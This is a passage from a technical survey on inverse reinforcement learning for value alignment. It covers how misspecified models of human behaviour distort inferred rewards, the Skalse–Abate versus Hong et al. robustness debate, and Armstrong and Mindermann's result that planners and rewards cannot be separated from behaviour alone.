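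Mutual information measures this dependence:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy).

H(reward) is the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the reward before it observes any behaviour, and H(reward | policy) is the average entropy that remains after it observes the policy. The experiment used four equally likely weights on speed, so the initial entropy is log 4 = 1.39. If all four weights lead to the same behaviour, the information gain is zero. If one weight leads to overtaking and three to merging, the gain is 0.56, and if they split two and two, it is log 2 = 0.69. The measured gains are very close to these three values.

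| Planning horizon | Information gained | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from acting on the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a second algorithm, which produces a single estimate of the reward. A similarity of 1 means the inferred weights have the right proportions. A return of 1 matches the best trajectory, and a return of 0 matches driving straight at constant speed.

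The experiment favoured the learner, which knew the driver's exact planning horizon. The second algorithm also started its search at the true weights. The simulated drivers did not act randomly, so the researchers added an artificial noise model, and the near-zero gain at seven steps depends partly on it. The four merges were similar but not necessarily identical, so a learner that assumed less noise might have told some of them apart.

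Chan and colleagues prove that the gap can be as large as possible. In their example, one action is worth a whole number between 1 and some maximum, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always picks the first action, whatever the number is, so the number can't be inferred from their policy. A Boltzmann person sometimes slips and picks the second, and the number can be calculated exactly from the rate of slips. But this result assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly. At β = 1, the slip rate is 1 in 8,104 if the first action is worth 9 and 1 in 22,027 if it is worth 10, so a learner would need to observe tens of thousands of choices to distinguish the two.

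In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), Laidlaw and Russell found a related effect in yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where a person must trade one kind of mistake against another. The more uncertain the decisions, the easier it is to infer that trade-off, because people decide clear cases the same way however they weigh the mistakes. Uncertain decisions also let the learner identify the trade-off when the person decides suboptimally.

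Chan and colleagues suggest that people could even learn to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. In the merging task, that would mean driving off the road.

### Options the person never considered

The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over the available options, so the learner also needs to know which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, fuller pack. Suppose β = 1 and the learner starts out giving equal probability to the flashy pack's reward being 2 higher or 2 lower than the cheaper pack's. If it knows that the shopper saw only the flashy pack, the purchase leaves these probabilities unchanged. If it assumes that the shopper saw both, one purchase raises the probability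 that they prefer the flashy pack to 88%, and three purchases raise it to 99.8%.

Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in four grids with patches of lava. They varied which paths the simulated person chose from and which paths the learner assumed the person chose from, with 24 random cases of each kind of error. They measured regret relative to a learner that had the correct list of paths.

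Adding paths that the person never considered did no harm on average when the person's choice was better than all of them, because the person would have rejected them anyway. When one of the added paths was better than the person's choice, mean regret was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the learner added a better path and also left out some that the person did consider, because the person's choice can then be the worst path on the learner's list. In one example, the person took the less bad of two long paths through lava, but the other paths on the learner's list were all shorter and had less lava. The learner inferred that the person preferred lava and longer paths. Such cases were rare but severe. The median regret was 0 for every kind of error, and the largest value was 24.7.

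Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large list of options. This makes the worst failure less likely, but the list was too large in the peanut example and in another of their tests, where the person considered only paths that end at the goal. The learner treated the person as having also rejected a path that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal, and this one mistake produced a regret of 0.67.

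### Seeing the task through different concepts

A person may also fail to recognise an option they can see. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. On some days she can reach the bakery from the street, but on others she can reach it only by cutting through an unlocked building. She treats all buildings as obstacles, so on those days she goes to the restaurant.

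Suppose a learner observes one trip to the bakery on a day with street access and two trips to the restaurant on days without it. Whenever she thinks she has a choice, she picks her favourite 90% of the time, and all combinations of preference and knowledge that the learner considers are equally likely at first. If the learner assumes she knows about the unlocked buildings, the probability of these trips is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if she prefers the bakery and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if she prefers the restaurant. It therefore assigns a 90% probability to her preferring the restaurant. A second learner also considers that she may not know about the buildings, in which case she would think the restaurant was her only option on the days without street access. This adds 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 to the total for the bakery and 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 to the total for the restaurant, so the second learner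 assigns an 83% probability to her preferring the bakery.

Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in three simulated mazes. The learner that modelled only reward was confidently wrong, while the one that inferred concepts and reward together was right. In an experiment, the inferences of 100 people were closer to the second learner's. That learner had an easy task, however, because it only had to decide whether the person understood the shortcuts. It also needed the trip on which the bakery was open to the street.

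The paper also shows that the concept error can reduce expected total reward by at most γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² times the largest difference between the true transition probabilities and those the person believes. This bound is too loose to be useful for the unlocked building. Mistaking a passable door for a wall gives the largest possible difference, 2, so at γ = 0.9 the bound is 180 × R_max, but the expected total rewards of any two policies can differ by at most 20 × R_max.

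Biased attention raises a similar problem. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who plan on a simplified picture of the road. A driver who tends to ignore ice drives straight over it and risks sliding into a parked car, so standard IRL could infer that the driver does not mind crashing. With the reward known, the researchers estimated the attention biases of 1,000 simulated drivers from 125 trips each. They recovered the bias about traffic cones well, but the one about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers usually attend to parked cars whatever their bias, so the bias rarely shows in their driving.

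### People who are still learning what they like

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) drops the usual assumption that the person's policy stays fixed. One of its examples is someone who tries several film genres before finding out that they like thrillers most.

What the learner can infer depends on how the person learns. A person has no regret in the long run if their average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. If this is all we know about the person, the learner can identify a best option but can't tell how the others compare, just as with a perfectly optimal person. For example, a viewer who watches only thrillers may enjoy only thrillers, or may enjoy all films equally.

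The learner does better if the viewer makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that converge to their true tastes. It can then ignore that the viewer is learning and compute rewards from the share of evenings spent on each genre. Suppose thrillers give the viewer a reward 1 higher than comedies do, and β = 1. The viewer picks at random for 20 evenings, then knows their own taste and chooses thrillers 73% of the time. After 100 evenings, the expected share of thrillers is 68%, so the learner infers a difference of 0.78. After 1,000 evenings, it infers 0.98.

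Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove error bounds for this method in both single choices and MDPs. The bounds get looser as the rarest choice gets rarer, and they hold only if the learner knows β. They don't cover a viewer whose estimates never converge, such as one who sees a single bad comedy and never watches another.

### People who are trying to teach

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found that people teach when they know that someone will learn from their moves, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected. One experiment used a grid of coloured tiles in which each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some participants just played for points, while others also knew that a partner would watch and learn from them. The second group took detours over several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops. On average, they returned to an already visited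 tile 1.4 times, compared with 0.1 times in the first group.

A standard IRL algorithm recovered the rewards better from the teachers than from the others, even though it treated the teachers' behaviour as ordinary. This result may depend on the researchers' restriction that only the goal tile could have a positive reward. Without that restriction, the algorithm could have explained a loop over orange tiles by assigning orange tiles a positive reward.

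*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows what a learner loses when it does not recognise that a person is teaching, using the example of a robot that has to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary person is equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, but a teacher always walks on the grass. Suppose the person takes the pavement, and both rules were equally likely at first. A robot that assumes ordinary behaviour is 67% sure that grass is forbidden, while one that assumes teaching is certain. The first robot's conclusion is right but too weak if the person is teaching, and the second robot has no grounds for its certainty if the person is behaving ordinarily.

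Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person is never worse than mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher. A robot that assumes ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because the teacher adapts to it. With an ordinary person, it does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because its model of the person is correct. The proof assumes that the teacher's adaptation helps the robot, and it doesn't show how much worse the second error is.

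They then tested both kinds of learner on the human data from the tile experiment. Even with people who were trying to teach, the learner that assumed ordinary behaviour did at least as well as the one that expected teaching. One reason is that the model of ordinary behaviour fitted 30% of these people better than the model of teaching did. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the learner that expected teaching fell to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance with real people.

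A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions much better than either model alone, but using it did not improve the inferred rewards. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor of behaviour can be worse at inferring what people want. In their example, though, the learner also has a wrong prior. It treats two possible preferences as equally common when one is twice as common as the other, and the worse predictor's errors happen to compensate for this. With the right prior, the better predictor would also be better at inferring what people want.

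## Does a small error in the human model mean a small error in the reward?

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so IRL can serve value alignment only if a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Two groups have studied this and reached opposite conclusions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, expect rewards to improve as human models improve. Skalse and Abate, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

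### What each standard model tolerates

Let f be the learner's behavioural model and g the way the person really behaves. Each turns a reward function into a policy. Given unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward for which f predicts the policy it observed. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. If f predicts for a reward R₁ the policy that the person follows under a reward R₂, then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. This is the core of the definition, because R₁ is what the learner infers and R₂ is the truth.
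2. If f predicts the same policy for two rewards, they are at most ε apart. The learner must therefore also succeed when its model is right.
3. The model f can produce every policy that the person might follow, so the learner never sees behaviour that it considers impossible.
4. The two models differ for at least some rewards. Otherwise there is no misspecification.

For the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, with STARC as the distance, these conditions mean that the model is ε-robust exactly when, for every reward R, a person with reward R behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of R. The person's errors must have the same effect as acting on a slightly different reward.

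The smell of bread that draws the shopper into the near shop is an error of this kind. Treat each outing as a single choice between home, the near shop and the far shop, worth 0, 6 and 8.1. The smell acts like an extra 3 for the near shop, so the learner infers 0, 9 and 8.1. The STARC distance from the truth is only 0.17, but this is enough to make the near shop look best. If the shopper cared a tenth as much about shopping, the values would be 0, 0.6 and 0.81, and the same smell would produce a distance of 0.52. A fixed bias distorts weaker preferences more, so the model is not 0.17-robust to the smell in general.

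Skalse and Abate used a stricter standard in their earlier work. The inferred reward had to have exactly the same best policies as the true reward, or rank all policies in exactly the same order. The table shows which errors about the person each model tolerates.

| The learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
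| Boltzmann rationality | Any pattern of mistakes, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Those of a person who acts like an entropy maximiser with a different reward but the same best policies | A wrong α only |

In general, none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition dynamics. Restricting the possible rewards can change this. For example, if only one move carries a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm because discounting doesn't affect which policy is best.

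Exact agreement is a strict requirement. Skalse and Abate's later theorems, covered above, showed that a nearly correct discount factor and nearly correct dynamics need not give a similar ranking. They had presumed otherwise when they published these results.

### A half-point change in behaviour can reverse the reward

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate ask whether a model is good enough if its predictions are always close to what people do. They call g a δ-perturbation of f if, for every reward, the policies that f and g predict differ by at most δ. The model f is robust to such perturbations if the inferred reward stays within ε of the true reward under all of them. They prove that this happens exactly when f always maps rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart.

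They then prove that no continuous behavioural model has this property under the STARC distance, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. A model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models.

A small error in the human model can make the learner infer the opposite of what the person wants. When a person with β = 1 makes a single choice between A and B, they pick A 50.25% of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if B is better by 0.01. These two rewards rank the options in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1, the maximum, but the resulting policies differ by half a percentage point. If the person prefers A by 0.01 but has a slight habit of reaching for B, worth 0.02, they pick A 49.75% of the time. A learner whose model leaves out the habit is wrong by half a percentage point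 about how often the person picks A, and infers that B is better.

Too little data has the same effect as a wrong model. Even with a perfect model, the learner would need to see about 108,000 choices to have a 95% chance that most of them are for the option this person prefers.

Skalse and Abate concede that the example alone is not very worrying, since few people have rewards so close to zero. Requiring rewards to be above some minimum size doesn't solve the problem, because their theorem still applies if the learner allows every reward of some fixed size. Most of a reward's size can lie in parts that don't affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 100.01 for A and 100 for B have the same size as 100 for A and 100.01 for B, and they lead to the same two policies as before.

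A minimum difference between options works better. Suppose the learner knows that the two options differ in reward by at least 1. At β = 1, the person then picks the better option at least 73% of the time. The learner gets the preference right unless the error in its model shifts that probability by more than 23 percentage points.

With three options, very different rewards can also produce nearly the same behaviour when preferences are very strong. Rewards of (0, 10, 20) and (10, 0, 20) both lead the person to pick the third option more than 99.99% of the time, but their STARC distance is 0.5. If we exclude both near-indifference and extreme preferences, a Boltzmann learner has a guarantee. With shaping and redistribution removed, the remaining rewards form a closed and bounded set on which different rewards always give different policies. So for each ε, some positive δ is small enough,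 although it may be tiny.

### A bound that shrinks as the model improves

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the learner's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ over a of p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) ),

where p(a) is the probability that the person takes action a and q(a) is the model's prediction. The divergence is 0 if the two agree everywhere. It is 0.37 if the person picks one of two options 90% of the time and the model expects a coin toss.

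They first show that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks any number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ · (1 − a)^(1−θ). With θ near 0 they want low numbers, and with θ near 1 they want high ones. The learner assumes Boltzmann choices, which is correct unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, the person's probability density on a sliver of numbers next to 1 is a billion times higher than the model predicts. If the sliver is thin enough, the person's overall behaviour still almost matches the model's predictions. But if the learner sees only one choice and it falls in the sliver, the learner infers that θ is near 1 when it is really near 0.

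The general theorem covers any task with continuous actions and any set of observations. There could always be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like in every state, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose reward is far from the inferred one. The theorem gives a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. That is too high, because an inferred value in the middle of a range is at most half the range from the truth. This limits the squared error to a quarter of the largest possible value, which is still large.

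*Supervised Reward Inference* cites the paper for this negative result, but Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely to matter in practice. The construction places the bias exactly on the actions the learner happened to observe. If the sliver is a trillionth wide, about three in 10,000 of the person's choices fall in it, so a longer record would consist mostly of ordinary choices.

Their main result therefore averages over the data that the person would actually produce. It also needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. As θ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with some positive curvature c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate should never make them switch to vanilla. Writing θ̃ for the inferred parameters and θ* for the true ones, the bound is

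E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ D(person ‖ model) ],

where the average on the right covers the states that the person visits, under their true reward. If the divergence falls to a quarter, the bound on the distance itself falls by half.

With unlimited data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. The learner chooses θ̃ to make the average log-probability of the person's actions as high as possible. Because of the curvature, the average at θ* is lower by at least (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
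2. No model can give the person's actions a higher average log-probability than the person's own policy does. The average at θ* is therefore lower than the average at θ̃ by at most D.
3. Combining the two gives (c/2) · ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ D.

The printed proof is longer and has a gap, because it averages over actions that the person chose under the true reward as if they were chosen under the inferred one. The shorter argument avoids this gap and needs the curvature only for the learner's model, while Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person.

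The bound is looser when c is smaller, and c shrinks as the learner considers a wider range of reward differences. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the person acts as if the difference were 1.1. At β = 1, the divergence is 0.00095. If the learner considers differences between −3 and 3, c is 0.045 and the bound on the error is 0.21, about twice the actual error of 0.1. If it considers differences between −10 and 10, c falls to 0.000045 and the bound rises to 6.5. If the differences have no limit, no positive c exists.

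Planning can break the log-concavity assumption. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where the value of moving up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Such cases arise because an action has the value of the best plan that follows it, and the best plan can change with θ. The larger of two straight lines bends upwards, which works against log-concavity.

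### The bound for wrong dynamics and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific biases. If the person has wrong beliefs about the transition dynamics, then

D ≤ 2|A| · R_max / (1 − γ)² · Δ,

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward and Δ is the largest total difference, for any action, between the transition probabilities that the person and the learner assume. If the person has discount factor γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, then

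D ≤ 2|A| · R_max / ( (1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*) ) · |γ̃ − γ*|.

Both bounds approach zero as the error does, but they can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second bound allows a divergence of 500. By comparison, if a person chooses one of two options 90% of the time, a model that gives each option equal probability has a divergence of only 0.37. A limit of 500 is therefore too loose to be useful in practice.

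These bounds don't contradict the earlier theorem about tiny errors in the discount factor, because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best. Without that assumption, potential shaping makes the likelihood flat in some directions, so c is zero and 2/c is infinite.

### Tests in gridworlds and a landing game

The experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. In three 8-by-4 gridworlds, a simulated person could go past patches of lava to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves failed to go in the intended direction 30% of the time. The learner was given everything except the goal's reward, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. It used exact probabilities instead of sampled behaviour, so any error came from the human model.

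Hong and colleagues gave each simulated person one of two biases. Some underestimated how often moves go astray, so they were too willing to risk the walk past the lava. Others discounted the future too steeply, so they were too drawn to the waypoint. The learner assumed neither bias. In all three grids, the error in the reward was small when the divergence between the person and the model was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased. One grid was much more sensitive than the others to wrong beliefs about the dynamics, but the divergence also rose faster there. The divergence was therefore a better guide to the error in the reward than the size of the bias was.

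The second environment was Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines push the craft sideways, and others had not finished learning the game. The learner received 10,000 observations at a time and assumed the player was nearly optimal. The results followed the same pattern as in the gridworlds.

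The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate games played by ten people. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, particularly when the pad was away from the centre. The researchers treated the network's policy as the true human behaviour. The learner's model was a mixture of this policy and a nearly optimal one. As the researchers gradually increased the human policy's share of the mixture, the error in the inferred pad position fell, and there was no sign that a nearly correct model led to a large error.

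This is good evidence about improving a model by mixing in more and more of the correct one. A psychologist who replaces one theory of human error with a better one doesn't have the correct model to mix in, and the new theory may be wrong in a different direction. The network also averages over ten people, so the test leaves out the differences between them and any habits the network failed to copy. In every experiment, the learner had to find only one number.

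### Why both conclusions can be true

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. The table shows three people who choose between A and B with β = 1. Each acts on a wrong value for the difference between the options, and the learner assumes that value is correct.

| True lead of A over B | Inferred lead | Share of A choices: predicted for the true reward, then observed | Parameter error | STARC distance | Reward lost per choice by acting on the inferred reward |
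|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 50.25%, 49.75% | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 73%, 75% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 88%, 98% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first error is the smallest by parameter distance, and the last is the largest. Under STARC, the first is the worst possible error and the other two are harmless. This is the weakness of Euclidean distance described earlier, and Skalse and Abate's main criticism of Hong and colleagues.

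In the first row, the machine always picks the wrong option but loses only 0.01 each time. Whether that loss is small depends on β. Someone with β = 0.01 who prefers A by 1 would make the same choices as the person in this row, but their loss would be a hundred times larger. In that case, the parameter distance looks small only because the learner assumed the wrong β.

Hong and colleagues compare the rewards themselves because, they argue, nobody can bound the loss without knowing the environment. In some new environments, a tiny disagreement between rewards leads to a large loss. They acknowledge that a small change in the parameters may cause a large change in the reward, and suggest that later work use a better measure. In their landing game, at least, the measure is reasonable, because an error in the parameter is a distance from the pad.

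The two sides also consider different sets of rewards. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the assumption of a single best fit. They also call strong log-concavity opaque and say that Hong and colleagues leave it mostly unexamined. This second objection is too harsh, given the counterexample and the experiments, but Hong and colleagues offer no general test for when strong log-concavity holds. They warn that someone who relies on the bound when the assumption fails could get a catastrophically bad reward without knowing it.

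Hong and colleagues point out that their negative theorem proves that a bad case exists but doesn't show that it is likely. The same is true of Skalse and Abate's results. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a model fails their definition of robustness if it badly confuses a single pair of rewards, even if it works for almost all others. They outline a probabilistic version. If the true reward has a 95% chance of belonging to some set of plausible rewards, the learner considers only that set, and the model is ε-robust on it, then the inferred reward is within ε of the truth with a probability of at least 95%. To use this, we would have to know which rewards people are likely to have.

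Worst cases can also be uninformative for reasons unrelated to the human model. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows it. Even so, every policy the learner could choose for a new environment has unbounded worst-case loss over the rewards that fit the demonstrations. The paper concludes that worst-case methods need a bounded set of rewards.

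### Newer results in between

In 2026, Villin and colleagues proved a guarantee that combines elements of both positions. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person follows the maximum entropy model, but with slightly wrong weights. The second assumption is close to Skalse and Abate's condition for robustness, but it also requires the same wrong weights to explain the person's behaviour in every environment. Instead of assuming a curvature c, they calculate how sharply the likelihood curves in each direction and leave out those where it is flat.

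Under these assumptions, a wrong human model increases the learner's loss by at most a constant times the person's own loss, meaning the reward they lose through mistakes in the environment where they lose the most. The learned reward therefore performs about as well as the person did, apart from the usual error from limited data.

The guarantee holds only if the wrong weights are very close to the true ones and the machine keeps the same randomness in its choices as the model. With ten-step tasks, an inverse temperature of 1 and feature vectors of length at most 1, the proof allows the weights to differ by at most 1/110, or about 0.009. In the first row of the table above, the person loses 0.00005 per choice on average from their habit, because it changes only one choice in 200. A machine that copies this randomness loses the same amount, but one that always takes the option with the highest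 estimated reward loses 0.01 every time, which is 200 times as much.

Two other results use average errors instead of worst-case ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* bounds the average error in the recovered reward by the average error in the learner's estimate of the policy, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) and by factors that depend on how well the data cover the environment. The paper measures policy errors in logarithms, so small errors about rare actions can matter a lot. Estimating that someone takes an action 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1% is an error of 0.69, the same as estimating 80% instead of 40%. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies learners that compare pairs of trajectories without seeing the full state of the world. In its analysis, the reward estimate depends on the learner's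 average belief error over each trajectory, so one badly wrong belief in a long trajectory doesn't necessarily ruin the result.

Villin and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover many human errors, because they don't look like the pursuit of a slightly different reward. A shopper who plans only two moves ahead ignores a shop three moves away but goes straight to it when it is next door. A learner could explain the first behaviour by giving the shop a reward of 0 and the second by giving it a reward of 10, but no single reward explains both.

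## Can the human model be learned from data instead of assumed?

A learner can allow for a shopper who plans only two moves ahead if its model of the shopper includes that limit. But nobody can list all of people's quirks in advance, so perhaps a learner could infer from behaviour both what people want and how they turn it into actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer the human model from behaviour alone. They call this model a planner. It is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce the person's policy.

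### Five explanations for the same trips

We can treat each outing as a single choice between home, the near shop and the far shop, worth 0, 6 and 8.1. The short-sighted shopper overlooks the far shop and always goes to the near one. All five pairs in the table fit this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward for home, near shop, far shop | Where a machine serving this reward would go |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted: picks the best option but overlooks the far shop (the truth) | 0, 6, 8.1 | The far shop |
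| Rational: picks the best option | 0, 1, 0 | The near shop |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst option | 0, −1, 0 | Home or the far shop |
| Indifferent: goes to the near shop whatever the reward | 0, 0, 0 | Anywhere |
| Reversed: picks the worst option but overlooks the far shop | 0, −6, −8.1 | Home |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs degenerate because anyone can build them from any policy without knowing anything about the person. The rational pair, for example, gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does.

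More trips don't help, because all five pairs predict the same trips. Observing the shopper in several environments helped earlier, when the learner was given the behavioural model, but not here. The reversed pair makes the same predictions as the true pair in every environment, because its two sign changes cancel out.

Every possible reward fits the behaviour if the planner ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an existing theorem to show that, whatever a machine does, its regret under some reward that fits is at least half the largest possible regret. For example, with two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that chooses by tossing a coin can have an average regret of 1, and one that favours either option can have more.

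### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They then show that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any pair that fits:

1. Start with the program for the simplest pair that fits.
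2. Add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The program now outputs the person's policy.
3. Add another short instruction that builds a degenerate pair from the policy, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy".

Similarly, adding two minus signs turns any pair into its reversed version. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't help, because the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

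This proves that the degenerate pairs are close to the simplest. Preferring the simpler pair would favour one of them over the true pair only if the true pair were more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but don't prove it. They argue that a sensible account of a person must specify many biases and the strength of each. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change how much people will pay for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with how the question is worded. Specifying a particular split into planner and reward therefore seems to require information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

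One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is that the behaviour is complicated too. If the brain computes actions from something like a reward and a biased planner, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain that pair, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. Their reasoning would also seem to count against finding the laws of physics by looking for the simplest theory, since a "law" that lists every event fits all the data. This reply shows that their conjecture could be false, but it depends on an assumption about the brain that is just as unproven.

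The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, since it is at most a few instructions longer than the true one. A few instructions can still matter, because if each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But the choice of programming language can determine which pair is shorter, and that choice is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants a thing or its opposite.

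### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions to choose between pairs of human model and reward function that produce the same behaviour. Optimality and Boltzmann rationality are both assumptions of this kind, but there are weaker ones.

The essay *Normative assumptions* mentions the assumption that people's stated regret is accurate. Suppose the shopper comes back from the near shop and says the far shop would have been better. This rules out the rational, indifferent and reversed pairs. If the shopper adds that the near shop was still better than staying at home, that rules out the anti-rational pair too, leaving only the true one. The essay also points out that people sometimes lie or mislead, so a learner that relies on what they say can still go wrong.

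Another approach is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has strong cards, but Bob is playing as if his are stronger, and she stays in the hand. This makes sense if she wants to win money and is judging by the cards. It also makes sense if she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and is judging by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same action, but we could tell them apart if we could see which evidence she used.

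*Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a simple rule for finding the reward in a computer program. The rule searches for a part that scores histories and a part that uses those scores to choose actions, and returns the scoring part as the reward. A short rule like this can find a very complicated reward. The essay concedes that this rule would find nothing in a human brain, and a rule that works on people would have to include knowledge of how they think.

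### Learning a planner from thousands of grids

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well human biases can be learned in practice under a few modest assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. They then added one of two assumptions, either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

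The planner is a value iteration network, a neural network that imitates the Bellman update. One layer combines the values of neighbouring squares, the next takes the maximum over actions, and the network repeats these two steps ten times. The learner can calculate how a small change in either the network or the reward would affect the predicted actions, so it can adjust both by gradient descent.

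When some tasks had known rewards, the learner trained the network on 7,000 policies from those tasks. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 other tasks until its predictions matched the behaviour. When no rewards were known, the learner first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents. It then used that network to infer the rewards, and finally adjusted the network and the rewards together.

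The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. Six agents each planned in a different way: one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead and one was underconfident. Six more planned in the same ways but with Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. The table averages the results over each group of six.

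| Learner | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann noise | 75% | 85% |
| Neural planner, learned with some known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Neural planner, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming one, since each fixed assumption did badly in one of the columns. But Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's inaccuracy hurt the learner far more than adapting to biases helped it. Their results support this only for demonstrators without noise, because with noise the exact planner earned about half as much as the learned ones. They didn't test an exact planner that assumes the right amount of noise, which might have beaten the learned planners in both columns.

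These grids are also an easy test, because a learner that finds the best square can earn nearly the full reward by going there and staying, even if it has misjudged everything else. Both methods assume that a person's biases are the same across tasks, which may not be true of real people.

The near-optimal start was essential. Without it, training the network and the rewards together earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The figure was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on what the demonstrators did. The network may have learned to predict actions almost without using the reward, like the indifferent planner in the shop example.

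### Learning what people believe

A narrower approach assumes that people plan well but misunderstand how the world works. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's beliefs about the transition dynamics from tasks with known rewards, much as Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β. The learner looks for one set of beliefs under which the person's actions make sense in every task. One task is not enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain any behaviour.

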